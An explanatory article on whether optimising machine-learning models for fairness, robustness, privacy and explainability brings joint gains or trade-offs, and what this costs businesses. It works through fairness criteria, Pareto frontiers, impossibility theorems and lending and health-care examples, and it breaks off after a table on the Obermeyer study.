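# Optimising AI models for several trust metrics: mutual benefit, trade-offs and the cost to business

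## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Banks, employers and online shops use AI models to decide who gets a loan, which job applications a recruiter reads and which products a customer sees first. Regulators and researchers want these models to be fair, hard to fool and explainable, and to protect personal data. Researchers have devised numerical scores, called trust metrics, for each of these properties. The organisation that runs the model also has a business objective, such as profit, sales or lower losses. When it tries to improve a model on several trust metrics at once, gains on one metric may help or hurt the others, and the changes may help or hurt the business objective.

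In *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, McCormack and Bendechache (2024) ask whether optimising for several metrics is mutually beneficial, but leave the question open. They call some cost to the business "undoubted" and ask for further study. They cite one credit-scoring study, in which Kozodoi and colleagues estimated how much profit fairness costs a lender, but a single study of one industry is weak evidence that the cost is undoubted.

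The survey is a systematic literature review. Its two authors found 971 papers, kept 63, and sorted the evaluation criteria in them under seven requirements that an expert group presented to the European Commission in April 2019. According to the Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), these requirements are fairness (together with diversity and non-discrimination), transparency, accountability, technical robustness and safety, human agency and oversight, privacy and the governance of data, and the well-being of society and the environment.

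A review like this can show which links researchers have reported, but not how strong those links would be in a particular product. McCormack and Bendechache link robustness positively with fairness, and transparency with human agency, but report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025) instead cites experiments in which fairness worsened as robustness or explainability improved. These findings can both be right, because "robustness" and "fairness" each cover several metrics, and the result may depend on which ones researchers measure.

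### Three questions in one

The passage in the survey conflates three questions. A developer can ask whether raising one trust metric lowers another, for instance whether a more private model treats groups less equally, and how optimising for a trust metric affects accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct. Whoever pays for the model can ask how it affects the business objective.

Accuracy is an unreliable guide to profit because some mistakes lose more money than others. Suppose a lender earns 1 unit on each repaid loan and loses 6 units on each default. Two models each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 applications, so both are 95% accurate. The first wrongly refuses 50 people who would have repaid, and the lender forgoes 50 units of income. The second wrongly approves 50 people who default, and the lender loses 300 units. A fairness intervention (a change to a model's data, training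 or decisions, meant to reduce a gap between groups) could therefore lower accuracy and raise profit, or do the opposite. It can also affect the business in ways unrelated to accuracy, such as a larger computing bill or fewer complaints.

Sources disagree on whether accuracy is part of trustworthiness. The European Commission includes it under technical robustness, while most work on trade-offs treats it as something to be weighed against trustworthiness.

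*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution* (Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues, 2026), the most recent general treatment, describes each trust property as a requirement that a model's behaviour stay the same under some change. A fair model behaves the same when a person's sex or ethnicity changes. A private one behaves almost the same when one person's record is added to or removed from the training data, and a robust one keeps working when it moves to a new environment. An explainable model is unaffected by irrelevant changes and responds predictably to relevant ones. The paper calls the trade-offs "not incidental" because a model gains accuracy on the data at hand by using every correlation that helps it predict, including correlations that the other requirements rule out.

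Yet Binkyte and colleagues also report a simulation in which using knowledge of cause and effect improved all four properties without reducing accuracy. The data were synthetic, so the causal structure was known; a firm with real customers rarely knows it so well. The paper thus contains both an argument that the properties conflict and an example of them improving together, and which applies depends a good deal on how one defines and measures each property.

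### Fairness between groups

Here $A$ is the group a person belongs to, $Y$ is the true outcome (1 if a loan applicant would repay), $R$ is the model's score and $\hat{Y}$ is the decision (1 for approval). Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for fairness between groups, and most are variants of three.

Independence holds when every group has the same approval rate:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)$$

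Separation holds when every group has the same error rates. Among people who would repay ($y=1$), each group has the same chance of approval, and likewise among people who would default ($y=0$):

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b)$$

Sufficiency holds when a score means the same thing in every group, so that applicants with the score $r$ are equally likely to repay whichever group they come from:

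$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b)$$

For a yes-or-no decision, $\hat{Y}$ replaces $R$, so approved applicants repay at the same rate in both groups. Rejected applicants would also repay at the same rate in both groups if they had been given loans.

An invented example illustrates the differences. Two groups have 100 loan applicants each, of whom 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. Three lenders each satisfy one criterion. The first group's figure comes first in every cell.

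| Lender satisfies | Approved | Approved, of those who would repay | Approved, of those who would default | Repay, of those approved | Would have repaid, of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 60% / 60% | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 93% / 80% | 60% / 30% |
| Separation | 68% / 56% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 94% / 86% | 50% / 27% |
| Sufficiency | 80% / 40% | 90% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 90% / 90% | 40% / 40% |

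Each lender fails the two criteria it did not aim for. The lender that satisfies sufficiency approves twice as many people from the first group as from the second. With that lender, people who would repay have a 90% chance of getting a loan if they are in the first group and a 60% chance if they are in the second.

A model either meets a criterion or fails it, and researchers usually turn the criterion into a metric by measuring the size of the gap. The independence lender has a gap of 0 in approval rates and 0.10 in error rates, while the sufficiency lender has a gap of 0.30 in error rates.

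### Robustness, privacy and explanation

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, defines robustness broadly, as acceptable behaviour under perturbations. Adversarial robustness is the narrower matter of small changes that someone has chosen in order to fool the model. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with the true label $y$, and a largest permitted change $r$, the usual metric is robust accuracy:

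$$P\big(f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \lVert\delta\rVert \le r\big)$$

An input counts as a success only if no permitted change $\delta$ makes the answer wrong. Checking every permitted change is NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works for all cases. Testers therefore tend to run a known attack and count the answers that stay correct. A stronger attack might lower that count, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless it comes with the size of the permitted change and the attack used. Binkyte and colleagues use "robustness" differently, to mean steady performance when the population or the method of measurement shifts. A model that is robust in this sense may still be vulnerable to attack.

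Differential privacy describes the training procedure, written $M$, which includes some randomness. Take two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record. The procedure is differentially private at level $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D)\in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D')\in S)$$

At an epsilon of 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. At 1 the factor is 2.7, and at 10 it is about 22,000, which on paper is a very weak guarantee. So a lower epsilon means more privacy. Developers typically reach it by adding random noise, and the noise tends to cost accuracy. (For neural networks they mostly use a slightly looser version, which adds a small constant to the right-hand side.)

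Explanations are harder to score. Many methods fit a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree, which imitates the complicated model and which a person can read. Fidelity is the closeness of the imitation. For a classifier $f$ and a surrogate $g$, *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives it as the share of $n$ cases in which the two agree:

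$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i)=g(x_i)\big]$$

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of explanation metrics, includes a local form of fidelity that compares the two models only near one input. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities, where lower is better. Fidelity does not depend on either model's accuracy, so a surrogate that perfectly copies an inaccurate model has perfect fidelity.

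### Metric, property and trust

Fidelity shows how a metric can diverge from the property it is meant to measure. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) compared neural networks with linear surrogates and found that some surrogates closely matched a network but missed what made it predict better than simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a related problem with using openly available language models as stand-ins for closed ones. Two models can agree in their predictions without agreeing on which parts of the input mattered.

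Fairness metrics have the same weakness. Suppose a lender vets applicants from one group carefully and approves 60% of them, but approves 60% of the other group at random. Its gap in approval rates is zero. Borrowers from the second group will default more often as a result, and those defaults will go into the data for the next model.

Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the properties as difficult to measure and open to differing interpretation. How they should be evaluated also depends on the use. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for developers and auditors, points out that software for screening job applications needs a different evaluation from software that inspects car bodies. It uses six dimensions of trustworthiness, while the EU has seven requirements. Steinle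 compares five frameworks and finds that all include privacy and some form of fairness, but only one includes reproducibility. The choice of list affects the answer to the main question. A joint gain is a change that improves two or more metrics and worsens none of those measured, so it is easier to find with a shorter list.

Researchers measure users' trust by asking users, as McCormack and Bendechache note. That trust depends on more than the model's scores, so people may rely on a model that scores badly or avoid one that scores well. A firm that hopes to win customers with better trust metrics is assuming that the metric tracks the property it is meant to measure and that customers will notice.

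### The Pareto frontier

Suppose a lender can choose among four models and cares about profit (in arbitrary units) and the gap in error rates between two groups. The figures are invented.

| Model | Profit | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.30 |
| B | 96 | 0.15 |
| C | 90 | 0.18 |
| D | 65 | 0 |

A lender that switches from C to B earns more and treats the groups more equally, which is a joint gain. A lender that switches from A to B halves the gap but gives up 4 units of profit. This is a trade-off, because no available model narrows the gap without reducing that lender's profit. A, B and D make up the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other available model beats on one metric without doing worse on another. C is not on the frontier because B beats it on both metrics.

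Whether a firm faces a trade-off therefore depends on where it starts, and so does whether the cost is "undoubted". The cost is certain for a lender already at A, but only because A is by definition the most profitable model available. For a lender at C, the claim that there is undoubtedly a cost is false. The definitions don't show how many firms are in each position. A firm may also mistakenly believe it is at A because it counts this year's loan income but leaves out the customers it will lose later.

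The same caution applies to experiments. A reported joint gain shows that the starting model was off the frontier. If that model was carelessly tuned, a firm with a well-tuned one may see no gain. The frontier also moves, because it consists of the models available at the time. More data or a better training method can add a model that beats A on both numbers.

The profit lost for each gain in fairness can vary a great deal along the frontier. Going from A to B costs about 0.27 units of profit for each 0.01 off the gap. Going from B to D reduces the gap by the same amount but costs about 2.07 units per 0.01, nearly eight times as much. A study that measures only the step from A to D would report a loss of 35 units without showing that the first half of the improvement costs 4.

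The frontier becomes less useful as a guide as metrics are added, because a model is eliminated only if another model is at least as good on every metric. Steinle applied this comparison to published trust scores for language models. In one set of eight scores, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored higher than a version of GPT-3.5 from the same year on adversarial robustness (64.0 to 56.7) but lower on fairness (63.7 to 77.6), so neither eliminated the other. Across the two sets of tests Steinle used, the comparison never eliminated more than 48% of the candidates.

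Steinle then drew 100 million random sets of weights for the metrics and found which model had the best weighted total under each. About half of the models on the frontier never came first. This could happen in the lending example if there were also a model E with a profit of 75 and a gap of 0.08. No other model would beat E on both numbers, so it would be on the frontier. But the lender would prefer E to B only if it valued each 0.01 reduction in the gap at more than 3 units of profit, and at any value above 1.25 it would prefer D to E, so E would never come first. Being on the frontier is therefore a weak requirement. To choose among the models that meet it, a firm has to decide how much profit a smaller gap is worth. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems are expected to document this kind of decision.

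## What mathematics says about conflict between trust metrics

Experiments can only compare models that exist, and later models may do better. A theorem can prove that no model can meet two requirements at once, or that some model can. But each theorem rests on assumptions about the data, and most of the disagreements below are about whether those assumptions hold.

### Fairness criteria that exclude each other

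In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that people labelled high risk were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both were right, because ProPublica had measured separation, while Northpointe had measured sufficiency, but only for people labelled high risk.

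Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are linked by arithmetic. Take one group of $N$ people and call those who reoffend positives. Four rates describe the tool's performance in that group:

- $p$, the base rate, is the share of the group who are positives.
- $PPV$, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk who are positives.
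- $FNR$, the false negative rate, is the share of positives whom the tool labels low risk.
- $FPR$, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk.

The tool correctly labels $Np(1-FNR)$ people high risk and wrongly labels $N(1-p)FPR$ people high risk. By the definition of $PPV$, the ratio of wrong labels to correct ones is $(1-PPV)/PPV$. Setting the two expressions for this ratio equal and solving for $FPR$ gives

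$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot(1-FNR)$$

If a prediction tool has the same $PPV$ and the same $FNR$ in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates must differ unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a $PPV$ of 0.8 and an $FNR$ of 0.25 in two groups of 1,600 people. With a base rate of 0.5, the first group has 800 people who would reoffend. The tool correctly flags 600 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the other 800, a false positive rate of 0.19. With a base rate of 0.2, the second group has 320 people who would reoffend. The tool correctly flags 240 of them and wrongly flags 60 of the other 1,280, a rate of 0.05. A person who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be labelled high-risk in the first group.

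In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If $PPV$ and $FNR$ had been equal for both groups, those base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than white ones, which raises the ratio further.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. It sets three conditions. Scores must be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are positives. Positives must have the same average score in both groups, and so must negatives. Calibration is a stricter form of sufficiency, and the two conditions on averages extend separation to scores.

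Let $x$ be the average score of negatives and $y$ the average score of positives. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, so the group's average score equals its base rate:

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p$$

The other two conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. For base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the equations reduce to $x+y=1$ and $4x+y=1$. The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and imperfect scores can satisfy them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The proof does not depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it applies to human judges too.

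With unequal base rates, then, a developer has to choose which criterion to meet exactly. But the theorems only rule out closing every gap completely, so a developer whose model has gaps on several criteria may still be able to shrink them all. The theorems also don't imply a trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If a better model raised $PPV$ from 0.8 to 0.9 in both groups of the example, with $FNR$ unchanged, the false positive rates would fall to 0.08 and 0.02, and the gap between them from 0.14 to 0.06.

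### Robustness and accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple set of data on which no classifier can be both very accurate and hard to fool. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

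Here $p$ is the reliability of the strong feature (no longer a base rate), and each weak feature follows a bell curve with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1. Let $p$ be 0.95, $d$ be 10,000 and $\eta$ be 0.03. A weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. A classifier that predicts $y$ from the sign of this average is right more than 99% of the time.

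If an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06, they can move the mean of the weak features from $+0.03$ to $-0.03$, and the same classifier is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is always 1 or $-1$, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. But a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right just 95% of the time.

The theorem says that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

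$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker who can change each feature by $2\eta$. To see why, consider an input whose strong feature points to $+1$ and whose weak features point to $-1$. If nobody is attacking, the label is almost certainly $-1$ and the strong feature happens to be wrong. If somebody is attacking, the label is usually $+1$ and the attacker has shifted the weak features. The inputs look alike, so a classifier that answers correctly in one situation is wrong in the other.

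With $p$ at 0.95 the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier can be 95% accurate both with and without an attack by relying on the strong feature alone. At 96% standard accuracy, robust accuracy can't exceed 76%, and at 99% it can't exceed 19%. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the data distribution.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied that real images are not like this. They proved that if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and stays correct under every change smaller than $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class. This works because an image changed by less than $r$ is less than $r$ away from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class.

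They then measured the distances in four standard image collections. Distance here means the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image collection | Usual size of attack | Smallest distance between classes, within the training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
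| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Except for a handful of duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, images from different classes are separated by more than twice the attack size, as the theorem requires. The data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed don't meet this requirement, because normal distributions extend infinitely and so the two classes overlap. Both theorems are correct, but Yang and colleagues' assumption seems better for curated photographs.

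Their theorem only proves that a suitable classifier exists. To build the one in the proof, a developer would have to know every image that could belong to each class. The networks they trained for robustness on photographs still lost accuracy, which they attribute to current training methods. A developer who can choose only among trainable models may therefore face a trade-off that isn't inherent in the data.

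The reply also doesn't apply to many business data sets. Two loan applicants can have the same income, debts and payment history, yet one repays and the other defaults. The distance between the classes is zero in that case, so the theorem is no use to the lender.

### Exact fairness and differential privacy

Fairness and privacy appear to conflict completely in Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*. Agarwal proves that if a learning algorithm is differentially private at some finite epsilon and is guaranteed to produce a classifier that is at least approximately fair, it can only produce constant classifiers, which approve everyone or refuse everyone.

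The proof starts from a classifier $h$ that the algorithm sometimes produces on one population. Under differential privacy, a small change to the data can reduce the probability of producing $h$ only by a limited factor, never to zero. Enough small changes will turn any population into any other, so the algorithm must sometimes produce $h$ on every population. The fairness guarantee therefore requires $h$ to be fair on every population.

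But if $h$ is not constant, it refuses some kind of applicant from one group and approves some kind from the other. One can imagine a population where nearly all the refused applicants would repay and nearly all the approved ones would default, which would make $h$ grossly unfair. The size of epsilon doesn't matter, because any finite factor times zero is still zero.

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) had already claimed in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that privacy and exact fairness are incompatible. Agarwal describes a gap in their proof but agrees with their conclusion and extends it to approximate fairness.

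The theorem has limited practical force because it applies only when fairness is guaranteed without exception, even on populations that no lender will ever meet. Cummings and colleagues showed that an algorithm can be private, accurate and approximately fair if it is allowed a small probability of producing an unfair classifier. *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) uses the slightly looser version of differential privacy and presents two algorithms that combine it with separation. Its results still show trade-offs between fairness, privacy and accuracy, though these are smaller if the model may use a person's group when it makes a decision. *Improving Fairness and Privacy in Selection Problems* (2020) gives conditions under which privacy and perfect fairness can coexist when the decision-maker can accept only a limited number of people.

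Small groups pose a problem that these relaxations don't remove. *How unfair is private learning?* (2022) proves that when data contain many subpopulations, some very rare, there are distributions for which any accurate algorithm that meets the looser privacy definition must be unfair. A private algorithm can't let one record change its output much, so it has little chance of learning from the only member of a subpopulation in the data. Firms seem more likely to meet this situation than Agarwal's imaginary populations. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, notes that private training does tend to widen accuracy gaps between groups.

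Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, dropped the privacy requirement and still found data on which no fair classifier is more accurate than a constant one. They defined fairness as equal opportunity, the half of separation that concerns people who would repay. It requires that these people have the same chance of approval in every group. One of their examples, translated into loans, has 800 applicants.

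| Applicants | Number | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| First group, weaker file | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| First group, stronger file | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Second group, weaker file | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Second group, stronger file | 200 | 160 (80%) |

A lender that approves everyone makes 520 correct decisions. Refusing the 300 applicants in the top row raises this to 550, but only 36% of the first group's good payers then get a loan, compared with all of the second group's. To restore equal opportunity, the lender would also have to refuse 64% of the second group's good payers, which would lose about 137 correct decisions to keep a gain of 30. Refusing only some of the top row doesn't help, because the gain and the loss shrink in proportion. Approving everyone is therefore the most accurate policy that satisfies equal opportunity.

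The example depends on the lender being unable to predict with certainty who will repay. If the lender could tell this from the files, a perfect classifier would be possible and would satisfy equal opportunity. Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition under which equal opportunity is compatible with higher accuracy than a constant classifier achieves, so the conflict doesn't always arise.

### Fairness constraints that raise accuracy

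Adding a constraint to an optimisation problem can't improve the best achievable result if the optimiser is measuring the right thing. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies a case where the optimiser is measuring the wrong thing because the training data misrepresent one group.

In their model a disadvantaged group makes up a share $r$ of the population. The best possible classifier approves the same share of each group and is wrong about a random fraction $\eta$ of people in each. The records for the advantaged group are accurate. In the disadvantaged group, a positive example stays in the data with probability $\beta_{POS}$ and a negative one with probability $\beta_{NEG}$, and someone then mislabels each remaining positive as negative with probability $\nu$. With unlimited data, an algorithm that minimises errors on these biased records subject to equal opportunity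 finds the best classifier for the true population if

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu) - \eta\beta_{NEG}\big] > 0$$

$$(1-r)(1-2\eta) + r\big[(1-\eta)\beta_{NEG} - \eta\beta_{POS}(1-2\nu)\big] > 0$$

If the first condition fails, the algorithm refuses everyone, and if the second fails, it approves everyone. Both conditions hold whenever the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population and $\eta$ is below a third, no matter how severe the bias is.

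Suppose the disadvantaged group is a quarter of all applicants, $\eta$ is 0.2, and the best classifier would approve half of each group. No records are missing, but half of the disadvantaged group's good payers are recorded as defaulters. Of every 100 people in that group whom the best classifier would approve, 80 would repay, but the records show only 40 repaying. An algorithm that minimises recorded errors therefore refuses the whole group. Under equal opportunity, it could do this only by refusing the advantaged group as well. That group's records are accurate, so refusing it would cause too many errors, and the algorithm selects the best classifier instead.

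| | Accuracy on the biased records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the constraint | 78.75% | 72.5% |
| With equal opportunity | 76.25% | 80% |

The constraint raises true accuracy by 7.5 points and closes the gap between good payers in the two groups, so accuracy and fairness both improve. But a lender that checked the result against its own records would see accuracy fall by 2.5 points and might conclude that fairness requires giving up some accuracy.

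Full separation also works when positives are missing from the data, but fails when people have mislabelled positives as negatives, because the best classifier then appears to have unequal false positive rates. Independence can fail even when positives are only missing. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the equal-opportunity result to any data distribution, provided that the most accurate classifier is fair and also robust in a sense that the proof defines.

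Blum and Stangl's result depends heavily on their assumption of equal base rates, which is also one of the two cases in which the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues found disappears. Forcing equality may reduce accuracy if one group really does default more often, but it may restore accuracy if the difference comes from faulty records. Two lenders with identical data could be in opposite situations, so a lender needs outside evidence about how its records were produced. Such evidence sometimes exists for crime. Blum and Stangl cite offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates.

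### Robust and private estimation

Robustness and privacy can support each other when "robust" means that an estimate stays accurate despite tampering with the training data. *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for turning a robust estimator into a private one. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) shows that sufficiently reliable private estimators are already robust.

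The step from privacy to robustness follows from the definition of differential privacy. Changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so changing $k$ records multiplies it by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Suppose an estimator has an epsilon of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of being badly wrong. If an attacker rewrites any 10 records, that chance rises to at most $e^{10}$ in a million, or about 2%. The estimator must already be very reliable for this argument to help, because one that failed once in a hundred times would get no useful protection against the same attack.

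In the other direction, a robust estimate such as the median of 1,001 incomes can be made private. The median is robust because moving it past 50 other incomes requires altering about 50 records. The private version scores each candidate answer by the number $k$ of records that someone would have to alter to make it the median, then picks an answer at random with probability proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon k/2}$. Changing one person's record changes each $k$ by at most 1, so no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 1$, an answer 50 incomes away from the median is about 70 billion times less likely than the median itself, so the estimate stays accurate, provided that the range of candidate answers is limited.

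Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues applied the method to harder problems, such as estimating the mean and covariance of high-dimensional data. None of these results cover the attacks that Tsipras and colleagues studied, where someone alters an input after training. A bank that trains its fraud model privately gains some protection against planted records, but the theorems don't guarantee any against a fraudster who disguises a transaction.

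### Conflict as a clash over stability

Binkyte and colleagues describe every trust goal as requiring a model to stay stable under some set of changes, which offers a common explanation for these results. On this account, two goals should conflict where one requires the model to ignore a change that the other requires it to respond to.

This account fits the results on privacy well. To stay private, Agarwal's algorithm must barely respond to changes in the data, but to stay fair it must respond when the population changes. Private and robust estimators both have to withstand changes to training records, so the same design works for both. The account also fits the dispute over robustness reasonably well, since an accurate classifier has to use the weak features and a robust one has to ignore shifts in them.

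The account based on "incompatible stability requirements" fits the fairness theorems less well. Separation and sufficiency both concern the same change, from one group to another, but separation holds the outcome fixed while sufficiency holds the score fixed. The conflict between them follows from unequal base rates, and the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues uses only counts of people and sums of scores. The account also doesn't predict the size of any trade-off, whereas Chouldechova's formula gives an exact false positive rate.

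Binkyte and colleagues propose using knowledge of cause and effect so that a model ignores only the influences it should ignore. A lender might block the effect of ethnicity that runs through an applicant's postcode but keep any effect that runs through income, if it judged that effect legitimate. A causal diagram might help a developer decide which fairness criterion suits the case, but it could not overturn the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues. It would not obviously help with the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed either. In that data, the label generates both the strong and the weak features, and the difference between them is how far an attacker can move them. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some tensions, such as the loss of usefulness under stronger privacy, may never be fully resolved.

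Their evidence that the remedy works is the simulation, in which they compared five methods on synthetic data for 6,000 patients. The patients might need readmission to hospital within 30 days of discharge. In the simulated data, age affects readmission legitimately through laboratory results, and illegitimately both directly and through the type of insurance. A misleading measurement also varies between hospitals. The model based on the full causal diagram kept only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital, and it scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with partial causal knowledge, trained on data from more hospitals, was the most robust.

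The design favoured the causal model, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They defined explainability as the share of the model's behaviour that comes from legitimate features, so a model built only from those features automatically gets a perfect score. Both the fairness and the privacy measures depended on insurance type, and dropping that variable improved both. Only the causal model received the hospital's identity directly, which may account for some of its lead in accuracy. They also tried just one causal diagram with one set of coefficients, and did not test how much of the gain would remain if the diagram contained errors.

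## Economic models of what trust metrics do to profit

The usual argument that trust metrics cost money rests on a fact about optimisation. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of models that a firm could run, $\pi(m)$ the profit from model $m$, and $\mathcal{F}$ the models in $\mathcal{M}$ that pass some test of fairness, privacy or robustness. Then

$$\max_{m\in\mathcal{F}} \pi(m) \;\le\; \max_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \pi(m)$$

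because the best model that passes the test was already available without the test. When bad weather forces airlines to reschedule flights, for example, the cheapest overall plan costs some airlines more than others, and a planner who spreads the burden evenly raises the total cost.

The inequality guarantees that profit can't rise, but profit need not fall. It also applies only to the quantity that the firm is maximising, which may not be its real profit. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) lists four assumptions behind the claim that fairness inherently reduces profit: the optimisation has a single best solution, the data are a representative sample, the objective matches the firm's true goal, and the model's decisions don't affect later profits. The paper notes that a model's bias often comes from the failure of one of these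 assumptions. The economic models below are all about fairness, though the inequality holds for any trust metric.

### Equally profitable models

Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and receives 100 applications from each of two groups. The 60 safest applicants include 40 from the first group and 20 from the second. The next 80 are equally risky, with 50 from the first group and 30 from the second. The lender expects the same profit whichever 40 of those 80 it approves. If all 40 come from the first group, the approval rates are 80% and 20%. If 10 come from the first group and 30 from the second, both rates are 50%.

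In this case, fairness improves while profit stays the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on predicting people's occupations from their online biographies, in which removing explicit mentions of gender narrowed the gender gap without lowering overall accuracy. They add that a firm is unlikely to find the fairer of two equally profitable models by accident, because optimising for profit alone doesn't favour it.

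Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Testing the Fairness-Improvability of Algorithms* that US federal law often permits an algorithm that disproportionately harms one group if the harm is necessary for a legitimate business interest. A firm can't easily claim necessity if a fairer model would earn as much.

### Unrepresentative data

A firm that trains on whatever data it has may pick the wrong model for its actual customers. Suppose 90% of a lender's records come from one group, but half of its new applicants come from another. The lender can use one of two lending rules, and every mistake costs it the same amount.

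| | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Accuracy on the records | Accuracy on new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 90% | 60% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Rule 2 | 88% | 75% | 86.7% | 81.5% |

The lender would choose rule 1 based on its records. If it had to keep the gap in accuracy below 15 points, it would choose rule 2, and both fairness and profit would be higher. But a lender that knew about the imbalance could weight its records to match its applicants and choose rule 2 without the constraint. The constraint raises profit only by making up for a mistake that the lender hasn't noticed.

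### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-documented case of a wrong objective comes from American health care. Health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complex needs. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of them using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

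At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and it accurately predicted next year's medical costs, as it was built to do. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, actual costs were similar, at $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, because they received less care. Using predicted cost as a measure of illness therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

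Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. They compared the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs incurred by the top 3% | Share of the top 3% who are Black |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Flare-ups of chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

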